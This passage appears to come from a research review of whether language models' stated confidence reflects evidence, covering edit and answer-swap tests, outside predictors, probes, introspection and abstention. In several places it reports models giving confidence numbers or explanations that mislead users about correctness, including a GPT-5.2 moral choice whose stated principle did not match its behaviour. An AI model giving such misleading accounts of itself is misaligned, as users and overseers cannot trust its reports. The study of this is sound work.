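Three of the models did much better when they reasoned before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and worked from the total, which gave weights of 58 to 67 for both the list and the summary. If a model miscounted, its answer was based on the wrong total. Among three newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

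The researchers infer that the models in their main tests keep no running count of the evidence and make a new estimate from the text each time. That estimate is still grounded, because it depends on the tosses. But two equal numbers from the same model, based on the same evidence, can change differently after what comes next. So if two models' numbers move by different amounts, an evaluator can't conclude that only one of the models is using the evidence.

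Most questions have no formula for the right probability, but evaluators can measure how often a model answers correctly with the evidence it has. Li, Shung and Stadie, whose celiac disease example appeared earlier, did this with medical cases and factual questions. They showed a model the same case with different combinations of history, examination, scans and other tests, sampled several answers for each combination, and calculated the share that were right. Before answering, the model also stated how likely it was to be right.

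For Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, changes in stated confidence had a correlation with changes in the success rate of 0.25 on hospital records, 0.37 on medical exam questions, and 0.41 on factual questions that took three steps to answer. Kimi's stated confidence changed with the evidence, but only weakly. A success rate estimated from a few sampled answers is imprecise, which would lower the correlation even if the model's confidence were perfect. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers raised the correlations to between 0.47 and 0.63 through training. They trained the model's probability of choosing to answer, rather than ask for more information, to match the success rate.

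### Patients who get worse and patients who recover

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had their main model, Qwen3-8B, estimate the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a mechanical ventilator within 24 hours. In 4,545 cases based on real patient records, they changed the new breathing measurements but kept the earlier record and the model's previous estimate the same.

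| Size of the change in the measurements | Average effect when breathing got worse | Average effect when breathing improved |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Moderate | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Strong | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

The estimates nearly always moved in the right direction, and stronger evidence moved them further. They rose more for bad news than they fell for matched good news, partly because an estimate of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction. On this measure, subtle good news had a slightly larger effect than subtle bad news, but strong bad news still had a larger effect than strong good news, by 16 percentage points.

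This doesn't prove that the model overreacts to bad news, because edits matched in size may not reveal equally much about the patient. A drop in blood oxygen may predict ventilation better than an equal rise predicts recovery, in which case the estimate should move further for the drop.

Zeng and Zhang used a different edit to test for copying. They kept the patient's measurements the same and changed the previous estimate in the prompt from 10% to 90%, which raised the model's new estimate by 26 points on average. The previous estimates were invented, and the new ones were less accurate when the invented number pointed toward the wrong outcome. Giving some weight to a real earlier assessment is reasonable, because it may reflect information that is no longer in view. Here, however, the model's estimate depended partly on an invented number as well as on the patient's measurements.

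On the unedited records, the same model had an AUROC of 0.545 and a Brier score of 0.281. Predicting 50% for every patient would have given a better Brier score, 0.25. The model's estimates responded to the right measurements, in the right direction and in the right order, but were still nearly useless as forecasts. This kind of grounding shows that a number depends on the evidence, but not that the model knows what the evidence means.

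### Keeping the question and swapping the answer

An evaluator can also leave the evidence alone and change the answer the model rates. If the evaluator replaces a correct diagnosis with a poor one, model G's number should fall, while model I will still write 80%. This test works on questions with no document to remove. It also catches a model that bases its number only on how hard the question looks, because that number won't change when only the answer does.

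In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) tested two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, by swapping answers. For each question, they sampled 30 answers from the model, swapped them in one at a time, and recorded the probability the model gave to each possible confidence rating, such as the numbers from 0 to 9. They then compared these probabilities for every pair of answers.

Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities of the ratings for two answers, and M is the average of P and Q, it is

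JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The result is zero when the answer makes no difference to the rating, and it grows as the ratings separate. For both models, most pairs were close to zero. Seo and colleagues call this answer-independence and argue that it is a main cause of overconfidence, since a model that ignores its answer can't give a lower number when the answer is wrong. Two methods of tracing which parts of the prompt influenced the rating also gave the answer little importance.

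The evidence for complete independence is weaker than the term suggests. Ratings for two answers count as similar if their divergence is at most 0.1. Suppose a model always writes 9 for one answer, but for another it writes 9 with 85% probability and 0 otherwise. These ratings count as similar, although they average 9 for the first answer and 7.65 for the second. Some sampled answers may also be rewordings of each other, or equally wrong, and so should get the same rating. The stronger evidence is that the ratings hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. On three sets of questions, AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.53 for Gemma and between 0.51 and 0.56 for Llama.

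*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a different pattern in another swap test. One question was about Henry Feilden's occupation, which the model had given as "architect". The substitutes were "politician", "political leader", "priest" and "board game", which isn't an occupation. The study concludes that the number depended on the answer in the prompt, but hardly on whether that answer was correct. In both tests, replacing a wrong answer with the right one made little difference to the number, which is the result that matters most to a user.

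ADVICE is also the name of the remedy that Seo and colleagues propose. They took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and paired each right answer with a wrong one from the model's other samples. They then trained the model to do four things:

- keep giving the right answer;
- use clearly different confidence ratings for the two answers;
- give the right answer a higher average rating than the wrong one, by at least a set margin;
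- make the two average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, add up to 1.

Without the margin, a model could separate the ratings by rating the wrong answer higher. The last requirement is a simplification, because if a question has a third plausible answer, the probabilities of the other two should add up to less than 1.

The training raised Llama's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.77 on trivia. AUROC also rose on material the model hadn't trained on, from 0.51 to 0.69 on MMLU and from 0.51 to 0.58 on logic questions. Llama's expected calibration error on MMLU fell from 0.27 to 0.09. The model had therefore learned something more general than which trivia answers are right.

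Seo and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's greater reliance on its answer. But ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains the model on the Brier score of its ratings and uses no swapped answers, did better with Gemma. It reached 0.83 on trivia and 0.76 on MMLU, while ADVICE reached 0.77 and 0.66. With Llama, ADVICE did better. Training on swapped answers is one way to get more informative numbers, but not clearly the best way.

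### Changes that should matter little

A grounded number should also stay the same when an edit is irrelevant to the answer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave a model the same partly finished reasoning with and without extra material elsewhere in the prompt, and asked how confident it was. The model's confidence was lower on average when the prompt contained only the problem. Because the reasoning was identical, the difference must come from the surrounding text.

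It is harder to isolate the effect of particular words in the reasoning. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for phrases that went with high or low confidence in seven models. They mostly measured confidence as the probability of the chosen answer, not as a number the model wrote. Phrases such as "options hmm" and "answer wait let" went with higher confidence, although a person might read them as hesitation. Words such as "denote" went with lower confidence, perhaps because they are common in algebra problems, so such correlations can reflect the subject rather than the wording.

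The team therefore told the models either to avoid or to use the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. Avoiding them reduced the calibration error in six of the seven models, and using them reduced it in five, so opposite instructions often had the same effect. The instructions also changed the answers. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 27% to 50% when it avoided the phrases. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the phrases influence confidence, but their experiment doesn't separate the phrases from everything else that changes when a model has to reason in an unfamiliar way. Changing only those phrases in a finished chain of reasoning would be a cleaner test.

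False agreement among other speakers can have a much larger effect. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with 995 questions that a version of Qwen3 had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. One question was who served as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model always answered "Marcelo Viana", but changed its answer after seeing several other speakers agree on Jacob Palis. Across the 995 questions, misleading context reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.8%.

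The drop shows that an answer can be unstable even when every sample agrees on it, but changing an answer when others disagree isn't always a mistake. Suppose the model is 95% sure, and three independent speakers, each right 80% of the time, contradict it. Each speaker cuts the odds of 19 to 1 by a factor of 4, leaving 19 to 64, or a 23% chance that the model is right. The speakers' agreement was false, but the model could not have detected this. If it made a mistake, it was in treating the speakers as independent and well informed.

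Xu and colleagues could partly predict which answers would survive. They asked the model related questions, such as others about Viana's career, and multiplied the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the related ones. If a model always gets the main question right, but gets two related questions right 90% and 40% of the time, its score is 0.6. In a milder test with other speakers, accuracy fell by 18 points on roughly the third of questions with the highest scores and by 29 points on a similar share with the lowest. The model had been equally consistent on both groups beforehand, so its consistency hadn't revealed the difference in how much it knew. The study tracked answers, not stated confidence, so it can't show whether the model's stated confidence would have reflected that difference.

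### Other reasons for a number to move or stay put

If a model's stated confidence moves in the right direction, that is good evidence against model I, but better imitators can produce the same movement. One model may have learned that people sound surer after reading a supporting passage, and raise its number without connecting the passage to the claim. Another may believe whatever it reads. The table shows how these two would respond to edits of the worked example, in which all four models state 80% when given a report from a source that is right 80% of the time.

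| Edit | Model G | Model I | Goes up after any report | Believes any report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the report | 50% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Replace it with a report on another subject | 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Reverse it | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Describe the source as right only half the time | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Removing the report is the most obvious test but the least informative, because it identifies only model I as an imitator. The last edit identifies all three imitators here, though a model could also learn to write 50% whenever a prompt describes a source as unreliable. Using several edits that call for different responses is safer.

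The report on another subject works only if it resembles the original in length, position and style. For their factual questions, Li, Shung and Stadie padded every prompt that contained evidence to three paragraphs, adding related but unhelpful ones where necessary, so the model couldn't tell from the amount of text how much useful evidence it had. When Zeng and Zhang added neutral notes to their patient records, the risk estimates didn't change. Repeating old information changed the estimates by 0.7 points on average, while informative edits changed them by 12 to 45 points, so the model wasn't just reacting to having more to read.

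Another check is to vary the strength of the evidence, because a stock response wouldn't be expected to change in proportion to it. Kim and colleagues found that stated confidence was higher when a supporting passage came from a respected source than when it came from an anonymous post, and higher for detailed passages than for vague ones. But people also write more confidently after a phrase like "a university study found", so a model could pass this test by imitating them. Varying the number of observations is a better test because it doesn't change the tone. In the coin experiments by Li, Wu and colleagues, a summary of 64 tosses should count eight times as much as a summary of eight. In the three smallest models it counted between 0.7 and 3.5 times as much, which suggests that their answers depended on the proportion of heads and very little on the number of tosses.

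An evaluator can also make the opposite error and call a number imitated because it doesn't move, when the model already knew the answer. GPT-4o got 94% of Kim and colleagues' trivia questions right with no evidence and 96% with a helpful passage. Its stated confidence rose only from 91.5% to 93.3%, but the passage could add very little. An evaluator with access to the model's internal states can check whether removing evidence also removes a signal inside the model. Without that access, the evaluator needs questions whose answers the model can't have learned.

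In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in 203 questions about clinical trial results, and in the trial reports, with a made-up word such as "blirbex". A model can't remember anything about blirbex, so if its answer changes when it is given the reports, it must be responding to them.

In the same study, Mo and colleagues also replaced the treatments with ordinary objects, such as bowling balls, and with poisons, such as mustard gas. Nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still mostly gave the answers that the original trials supported, and they seldom chose "uncertain" after seeing the reports. One model wrote that the SIM card in its trial might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. Even when the prompt instructed the models to be skeptical, replacing the real treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by an average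 of less than 13 percentage points for each model.

Prior knowledge should keep the stated probability low in such cases. If the odds that a bowling ball lowers blood pressure are 1 to 1,000 before the trial, and the trial report is 100 times more likely if the treatment works than if it doesn't, the probability that it works rises to only about 9%. A model that believes any report would give a number near 100%. But the questions in this study began with words such as "Given these studies", and a careful reader might take that as a request to say what the studies found, however absurd. To learn how the model weighs the evidence, the evaluator should ask for the probability that the treatment works, then ask again with the reports removed.

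## Whether an outside model can predict correctness as well

Editing the prompt shows whether a model's confidence follows the evidence in it. This reveals less when there is no document to edit and a grounded number would have to come from an internal state, such as how firmly the model recalls a fact. To look for such a source, an evaluator can give a second model the question, and perhaps the first model's answer, and have it predict whether that answer is right. If the second model predicts this as well as the first, the first model's confidence doesn't require access to its own internal state. Information that only the first model could use is called privileged knowledge.

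An outside model will probably predict correctness about as well as the model itself when both rely on public signs of difficulty. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes a predictor that has learned that a model does badly on history. It will predict failure on a question about Abraham Lincoln even if the model knows the answer. Even so, in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), using a model's hidden states improved predictions of correctness over features of the prompt by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise.

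### Two large models predict themselves and each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the test with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. Both models answered questions from MMLU, and a grading model marked their answers using the answer key. The team then trained each model on about 10,000 graded answers to predict its own correctness, and separately the other's. They tested the predictors on about 3,500 other questions, taking the probability of "yes" as the confidence.

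In one version, the predictors saw the full answer, which favors whichever model knows more about the subject. In the other, they saw only the question and the name of the model that would answer it.

| Predictor | Model that answers | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
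| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Xiao and colleagues emphasize accuracy. Without seeing the answers, Llama correctly predicted whether it would be right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen correctly predicted whether Llama would be right 78.2% of the time. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a program that always predicted "correct" would have done as well as either. The AUROCs of 0.747 and 0.753 are better evidence that the two models predict equally well, because a constant prediction would score 0.5.

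Qwen predicted its own correctness better than Llama did, but it also predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Averaging over the two models removes the effect of this difference in ability. When given only the question, the models averaged 0.755 on themselves and 0.743 on each other. When also given the answers, they averaged 0.813 on themselves and 0.830 on each other, so neither result is good evidence of self-knowledge.

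If correctness is mostly predictable from public information, one predictor should work for many models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, including its own. This shared predictor's AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's graded answers. It also predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's graded answers (AUROC 0.867 versus 0.835).

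The shared predictor learned from eight times as many graded answers as each separate one, so its lead doesn't mean that outsiders have an inherent advantage. But what it learned carried over to Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, a model outside its training data, where it reached 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi's own record. That would be surprising if Phi's successes depended mainly on information available only to Phi.

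The predictor transferred less well to new kinds of question. On trivia it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia, but its expected calibration error was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Adjusting its probabilities with 5% of the trivia data removed most of the difference.

### The same comparison with stated confidence

These predictors had special training, but users see what a model says without that training. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question. The models replied yes or no before trying. They largely agreed about which factual questions were hard, and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

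For seven pairings of a model and a question set, Moran and Whiting asked the model 20 times and used the share of yes replies to predict whether it would be right. In six of the seven, the share of all the models that said yes predicted this better. On general-knowledge questions, the AUROC for predicting Claude 3 Haiku's correctness was 0.622 using its own replies and 0.750 using the group's.

A group average could beat even a model that has some private knowledge, because the errors of many models partly cancel out. Moran and Whiting also compared the models in pairs, checking whether the one that said yes did better than the one that said no. On the general-knowledge questions, the correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance was only 0.037, and it vanished among models of similar accuracy.

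One set of mathematics problems seemed to be an exception, but the reasoning models were often solving those problems while deciding whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge. But for a user, confidence based on a worked solution is well grounded, even though another model could read the same solution and reach the same number.

Outside models can also help predict correctness without stating any confidence. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) predicted whether a model's answer was right by counting how many of two large models from other families gave the same answer. For Mistral-7B, this gave an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.699 for consensus among Mistral's own samples. For Phi-3-mini, the two methods were about equal, at 0.801 and 0.809.

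### Questions on which the models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that tests like these hide privileged knowledge, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. Each probe read the hidden state of one model at the end of the question, before any answer. A self-probe read the target model, and an external probe read a different one. The premium gap is the difference between them:

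premium gap = AUROC of the self-probe − AUROC of the best external probe

The main models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On complete test sets, the self-probes had no consistent advantage. But any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 80 questions out of 100, and an external probe detects only whether the outside model will succeed. The probe will be right about the target on those 80 questions without any information from the target, and wrong on the other 20. Ashuach and colleagues therefore test the probes only on questions where one model is right and the other is wrong.

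They still train the probes on all questions. If they trained on the 20 disagreements alone, the external probe could learn that the target succeeds exactly when the outside model fails. It would then reverse its prediction and be right every time, again without any information from the target.

On the disagreements, self-probes beat external probes in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of factual questions. The advantage was about 5%, but this is not five points of AUROC. It is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the self-probe makes up:

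share of gap closed = (self − external) / (1 − external)

The raw differences are smaller. In a stricter version that added Qwen3-32B as another outside model, they ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine remained statistically significant. The gap for Gemma on trivia was 0.034, or 6.8% of the distance from the external probe's AUROC to a perfect 1.0. That puts the external probe at about 0.50, which is chance, and the self-probe at about 0.53, which is barely better. These figures are averages over layers, and the largest gap at a single layer was 0.081.

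In mathematics, the external probes matched or beat the self-probes. A plausible reason is that the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which is available to every model, while recalling a fact depends on what a particular model learned in training. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced factual questions to their names and nouns, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance. Much of what the probes detect therefore seems to be familiarity with the people and things in the question.

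Hard questions are common among the disagreements, so self-probes may do better there because they cope better with difficulty. Ashuach and colleagues reply that extra difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally. But their test also puts the external probe at a disadvantage. If that probe has learned to rely on signs that the outside model will succeed, those signs will mislead it on every question in the subset. The gap is evidence that at least one of the two models contains private information about its own success, but part of the gap may come from the outside model's misleading signal rather than from a useful signal in the target.

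### How far the two studies conflict

The two teams' findings conflict less than their conclusions. On complete test sets, both found that outside models predict a model's correctness about as well as the model itself does. Xiao and colleagues did not score the disagreements separately, and MMLU mixes recall with reasoning. If disagreements make up a fifth of factual questions and the model's advantage on them is 0.02 or 0.03, that advantage would be easy to miss in an overall score.

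The methods also differ. Ashuach and colleagues read activations that a model produces anyway, while Xiao and colleagues trained models to make predictions from text. When Llama learns to predict its own correctness, it still processes the question through its own layers, so it could in principle learn to use a private signal. But training favors whatever improves the prediction overall, and most of that improvement comes from public signs of difficulty. Scoring the four Qwen and Llama predictors only on questions where the two models disagreed would be a direct way to compare the studies.

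The evidence so far suggests that correctness can mostly be predicted from public information, though on factual questions a model also has a little private information about whether it is right. Neither study shows whether this private information affects the number a model writes when a user asks for its confidence, because one study used trained predictions and the other used probes.

### What counts as privileged access

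A model's self-report can depend on its internal state without giving the model an advantage over an observer. The standard example involves temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Comșa and Shanahan had Gemini write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether Gemini's temperature was high or low. They count a correct answer as a "lightweight" kind of introspection because the temperature affects the report through the sentence.

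Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this resembles reading a thermometer. A person who wakes up and sees a temperature reading taken while they slept can say whether they have a fever, but not by introspection. To count a process as introspection, Song and colleagues require it to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

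They then asked four GPT and Gemini models for "factual", "crazy" or ordinary sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. In a second experiment, a model was no better at judging its own temperature than at judging another model's from the same kind of text, and it did no better than chance at either.

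Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, turn the idea into two conditions. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if

- an observer who knows only the model's input and output text cannot reliably recover it;
- the model can access it because its internal states encode it.

Confidence can fail the first condition in the same way as temperature. Suppose a model writes a hesitant answer, rereads it and states 60%. The number may come from real internal uncertainty that made the answer hesitant, but anyone who read the answer could have given the same number. For example, in Podolak and Verma's experiment, a second model could largely reconstruct DeepSeek's confidence from its written reasoning.

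Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection also requires a model to represent its own states as states, not merely react to them. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal value crossed a threshold would have privileged access but wouldn't be monitoring itself in their sense. Confidence can be grounded without meeting this requirement, because the model doesn't have to represent the signal behind its stated confidence as its own.

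### Do models explain themselves better than others can?

The best evidence that models' writing draws on privileged access comes from their explanations rather than their stated confidence. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer and explained it. Other models then predicted how it would answer a similar case with one or two details changed, first without the explanation and then with it.

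The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

To test for self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In all five families, a model's own explanations scored higher than the replacements, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. If a predictor were right 70% of the time without an explanation, its accuracy would rise to 80.8% with the models' own explanations and 79.5% with the replacements, a difference of about one point.

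Reasoning models might gain this advantage from private reasoning that the other model never saw. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, also had an advantage, though theirs was the smallest. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men.

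Other 2026 studies found little or no such advantage. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. After training on the same data, each model predicted its own behavior no better than the other model did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) had mixed results, and Qwen sometimes predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. In forecasting, *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) estimated that self-knowledge added about one point on average when models predicted which considerations their forecasts would depend on.

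These results don't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, because explaining a decision just made is a different task from predicting behavior after training. Any advantage that does appear could also come from similarity rather than self-knowledge. Lindsey describes an argument that models predict others better the more similar they are, and that a model is most similar to itself. Mayne and colleagues' comparison doesn't rule this out, because they took their replacement explanations from other model families. Adding explanations from close relatives of each model would help to separate the two.

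### Why a tie does not prove imitation

An outside model can predict correctness as well as the original model when both use the same evidence well. In the celiac example, model G's stated confidence depends on whether it has the blood tests. An equally capable outside model given the same files will produce the same numbers, so both have an AUROC of 0.73. Model G has shown no privileged knowledge, but its confidence is fully grounded because it depends on evidence in the files, which both models had.

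A tie can also mean that there was little private information to find. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared 12 models across nine kinds of behavior. In its capability test, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, since the same subjects were hard for most models. A model with perfect insight into its own abilities would have had almost no chance to show it on that test. In tests of how models follow policies while using tools, up to 97% of the variation was specific to a model. A model's failure to predict its own behavior is more informative in those tests, although predicting a long task from its opening is also harder.

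An evaluator can find the source of a model's advantage by changing what the outside model sees. Suppose the outside model gets each patient's history but not the blood tests or any sign of who had them. It can then do no better than state 80% for everyone, as model I does, and its AUROC falls to 0.5. Model G now leads it by 0.23. That lead disappears when the outside model also gets the tests, which shows that G's advantage comes from them. Model I has no lead over the outside model in either case.

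## Whether the model acts on the confidence it states

A model acting as an agent decides when to answer, pass or ask for help. Those decisions are evidence about its stated confidence, even if an outside observer can predict its mistakes as well as it can. If "80%" is only a phrase that tends to follow an answer, nothing connects it to what the model does next. If the number comes from something that also guides the model's choices, the model should pass more often when it states a low number, and should need a higher number before answering when mistakes have worse consequences.

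### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and passing earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score from answering is

c − λ(1 − c)

which is above zero when c is above λ/(1 + λ). If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, λ is 1 and answering pays above 50%. If it costs four times as much, answering pays only above 80%.

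A model that acts on its stated 80% confidence should therefore answer when the penalty is 1, because the expected gain is 0.6 points. At a penalty of 4, the expected gain is zero. At a penalty of 9, the expected loss is one point, so the model should pass.

For a given penalty, a model that follows the rule should pass on the questions where its stated confidence is low. It should also pass more often as the penalty rises, even if its stated confidence stays the same. Current models do the first much better than the second.

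### Commitment and correctness

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) adapted an experiment in which a rodent chooses left or right according to an odor, then decides whether to keep waiting for its reward or give up and start again. In the version for language models, the model first answers a question. In a separate call, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be right, using one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or a number from 0 to 100. It has not yet been told that it may withhold the answer. In a third call, it sees its answer again, along with a warning that it is better to be safe than sorry, and either commits to showing the answer to a user or abstains.

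Four models answered without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. They took 2,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, which Kumaran had turned into multiple choice, and 500 science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated a decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

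The table gives the results across the eight combinations of model and question set. The first AUROC is the chance that an answer the model later committed to had higher confidence than one it withheld. Kumaran calibrated the answer probability on separate questions.

| Measure of confidence | AUROC for correctness | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, as a label | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
| Stated, as a number | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |
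| Calibrated answer probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 |

The median for numbers excludes Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where the model gave its confidence as 100 over 98% of the time. Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, had a median gap of +0.16 for labels on four question sets. So stated confidence predicted what the models would do better than it predicted whether they were right.

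A gap doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with the number. In the celiac example, model G's numbers of 65% and 95% are as good as the evidence allows, yet their AUROC for correctness is only 0.73. If G passes whenever its number is below 80%, the same numbers predict its decisions perfectly, for an AUROC of 1. In this example, then, even an ideal forecaster would have a gap of +0.27, which is larger than any of Kumaran's medians.

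Kumaran recognizes this problem and tries to solve it by removing the part of stated confidence that a straight-line fit can predict from the answer probability. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than guessing (median AUROC 0.49). In the reverse analysis, the part of the answer probability that stated confidence left unexplained predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

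Kumaran concludes that part of stated confidence concerns commitment and not truth. He argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the part not explained by correctness would be noise, and would predict neither whether the answer is right nor whether the model commits to it. But noise can affect decisions too. Suppose the evidence supports the answers to two questions at 70% each, and random error turns the model's estimates into 60% and 90%. If the model commits above 75%, it withholds the first answer and gives the second, although both are equally likely to be right. The model made its rating and its decision in separate calls, so the same error would have to occur in both. That is plausible when the model rereads the same question and answer each time.

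The analysis does show that, in these models, the labels added little information about correctness beyond the answer probability. But it can't distinguish a readiness to commit from errors in an estimate that the model then acts on. The answer probability is also measured when the model answers, while the rating and the decision both come from prompts that show the model its earlier answer. P(True) comes from that kind of prompt too, so it would be a useful third measure.

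### Signs of the decision inside Gemma

Kumaran also tested whether the model's activations predicted if it would later abstain. The test focused on the position just after the answer, where earlier experiments by Kumaran and colleagues had found an internal state that carries stated confidence. In Gemma 4, a probe at that position predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.94, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. A similar probe for correctness reached 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the probes reached only 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the signal arises after the model answers.

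The decision signal was nearly binary. The activations fell into two clusters, and the smaller one contained 15.7% of the cases, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma abstained. The probes for the later decision and for the answer's correctness used nearly perpendicular directions in the model's activations, which suggests that the model represents the two separately.

Kumaran tested for cause and effect by steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs. The pattern was the average difference in activations between cases with high and low stated confidence, minus the part it shared with the matching pattern for answer probability. Steering Gemma 4 toward low confidence made it abstain more often on 200 new questions. Steering it toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it rarely abstained anyway. Steering with the answer-probability pattern, also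 with the shared part removed, changed how often the model abstained too.

Kumaran proposes that the model's written confidence rating and its decision both come from the same internal state. The rating couldn't have caused the decision here, because the model never saw it when deciding.

### Readiness as a source of the number

These results raise the possibility that a stated 80% expresses how ready the model is to stand by its answer, which Kumaran calls commit-readiness, rather than an estimate of correctness or a habit of speech. If training has made a model cautious about medicine but not about trivia, it may be less ready to commit to a diagnosis than to a film title, even if it is equally likely to be right about both. Its numbers would vary between questions and predict its behavior, but they would mislead a user who read them as chances of being right.

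Such a number depends on the model's present state, so it isn't imitated. Whether it is grounded depends on how well that state tracks the evidence. In Kumaran's experiments the state tracked the evidence to some extent, since every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. For the non-reasoning models the difference ranged from 3 to 22 percentage points.

### Stronger evidence that confidence affects choices

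*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) had already shown a link between confidence and abstention. GPT-4o answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, then went through them again with a fifth option, to abstain, which it chose 57% of the time. Its calibrated answer probability from the first round predicted these choices far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. According to the fitted curve, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was about 77%. Under the payoff rule above, that corresponds to giving a mistake about 3.3 times the weight of a right answer.

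Gemma 3 27B abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time when steered most strongly toward high confidence. The team attributes 67% of this effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice.

That breakdown gives limited information. The team built the steering pattern from cases where the best answer was far more probable than abstaining and cases where it was only slightly more probable. Their measure of shifting confidence also includes the probability of abstaining, so it partly measures the choice it is supposed to explain. The experiment shows that the pattern controls abstention, but not that it is purely an estimate of correctness.

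The study also used stated confidence, given as one of ten labels. In all four models tested, the labels helped predict abstention even after accounting for answer probability, although they were worse than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran later ran a study to explain this result.

### Whether the number sums up what the model acts on

A model's number can guide its choices and still leave out something that the choices depend on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test for this without assuming anything about the model's goals. They ask for a probability that a patient has a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the probability is the belief behind the decision, two things should hold:

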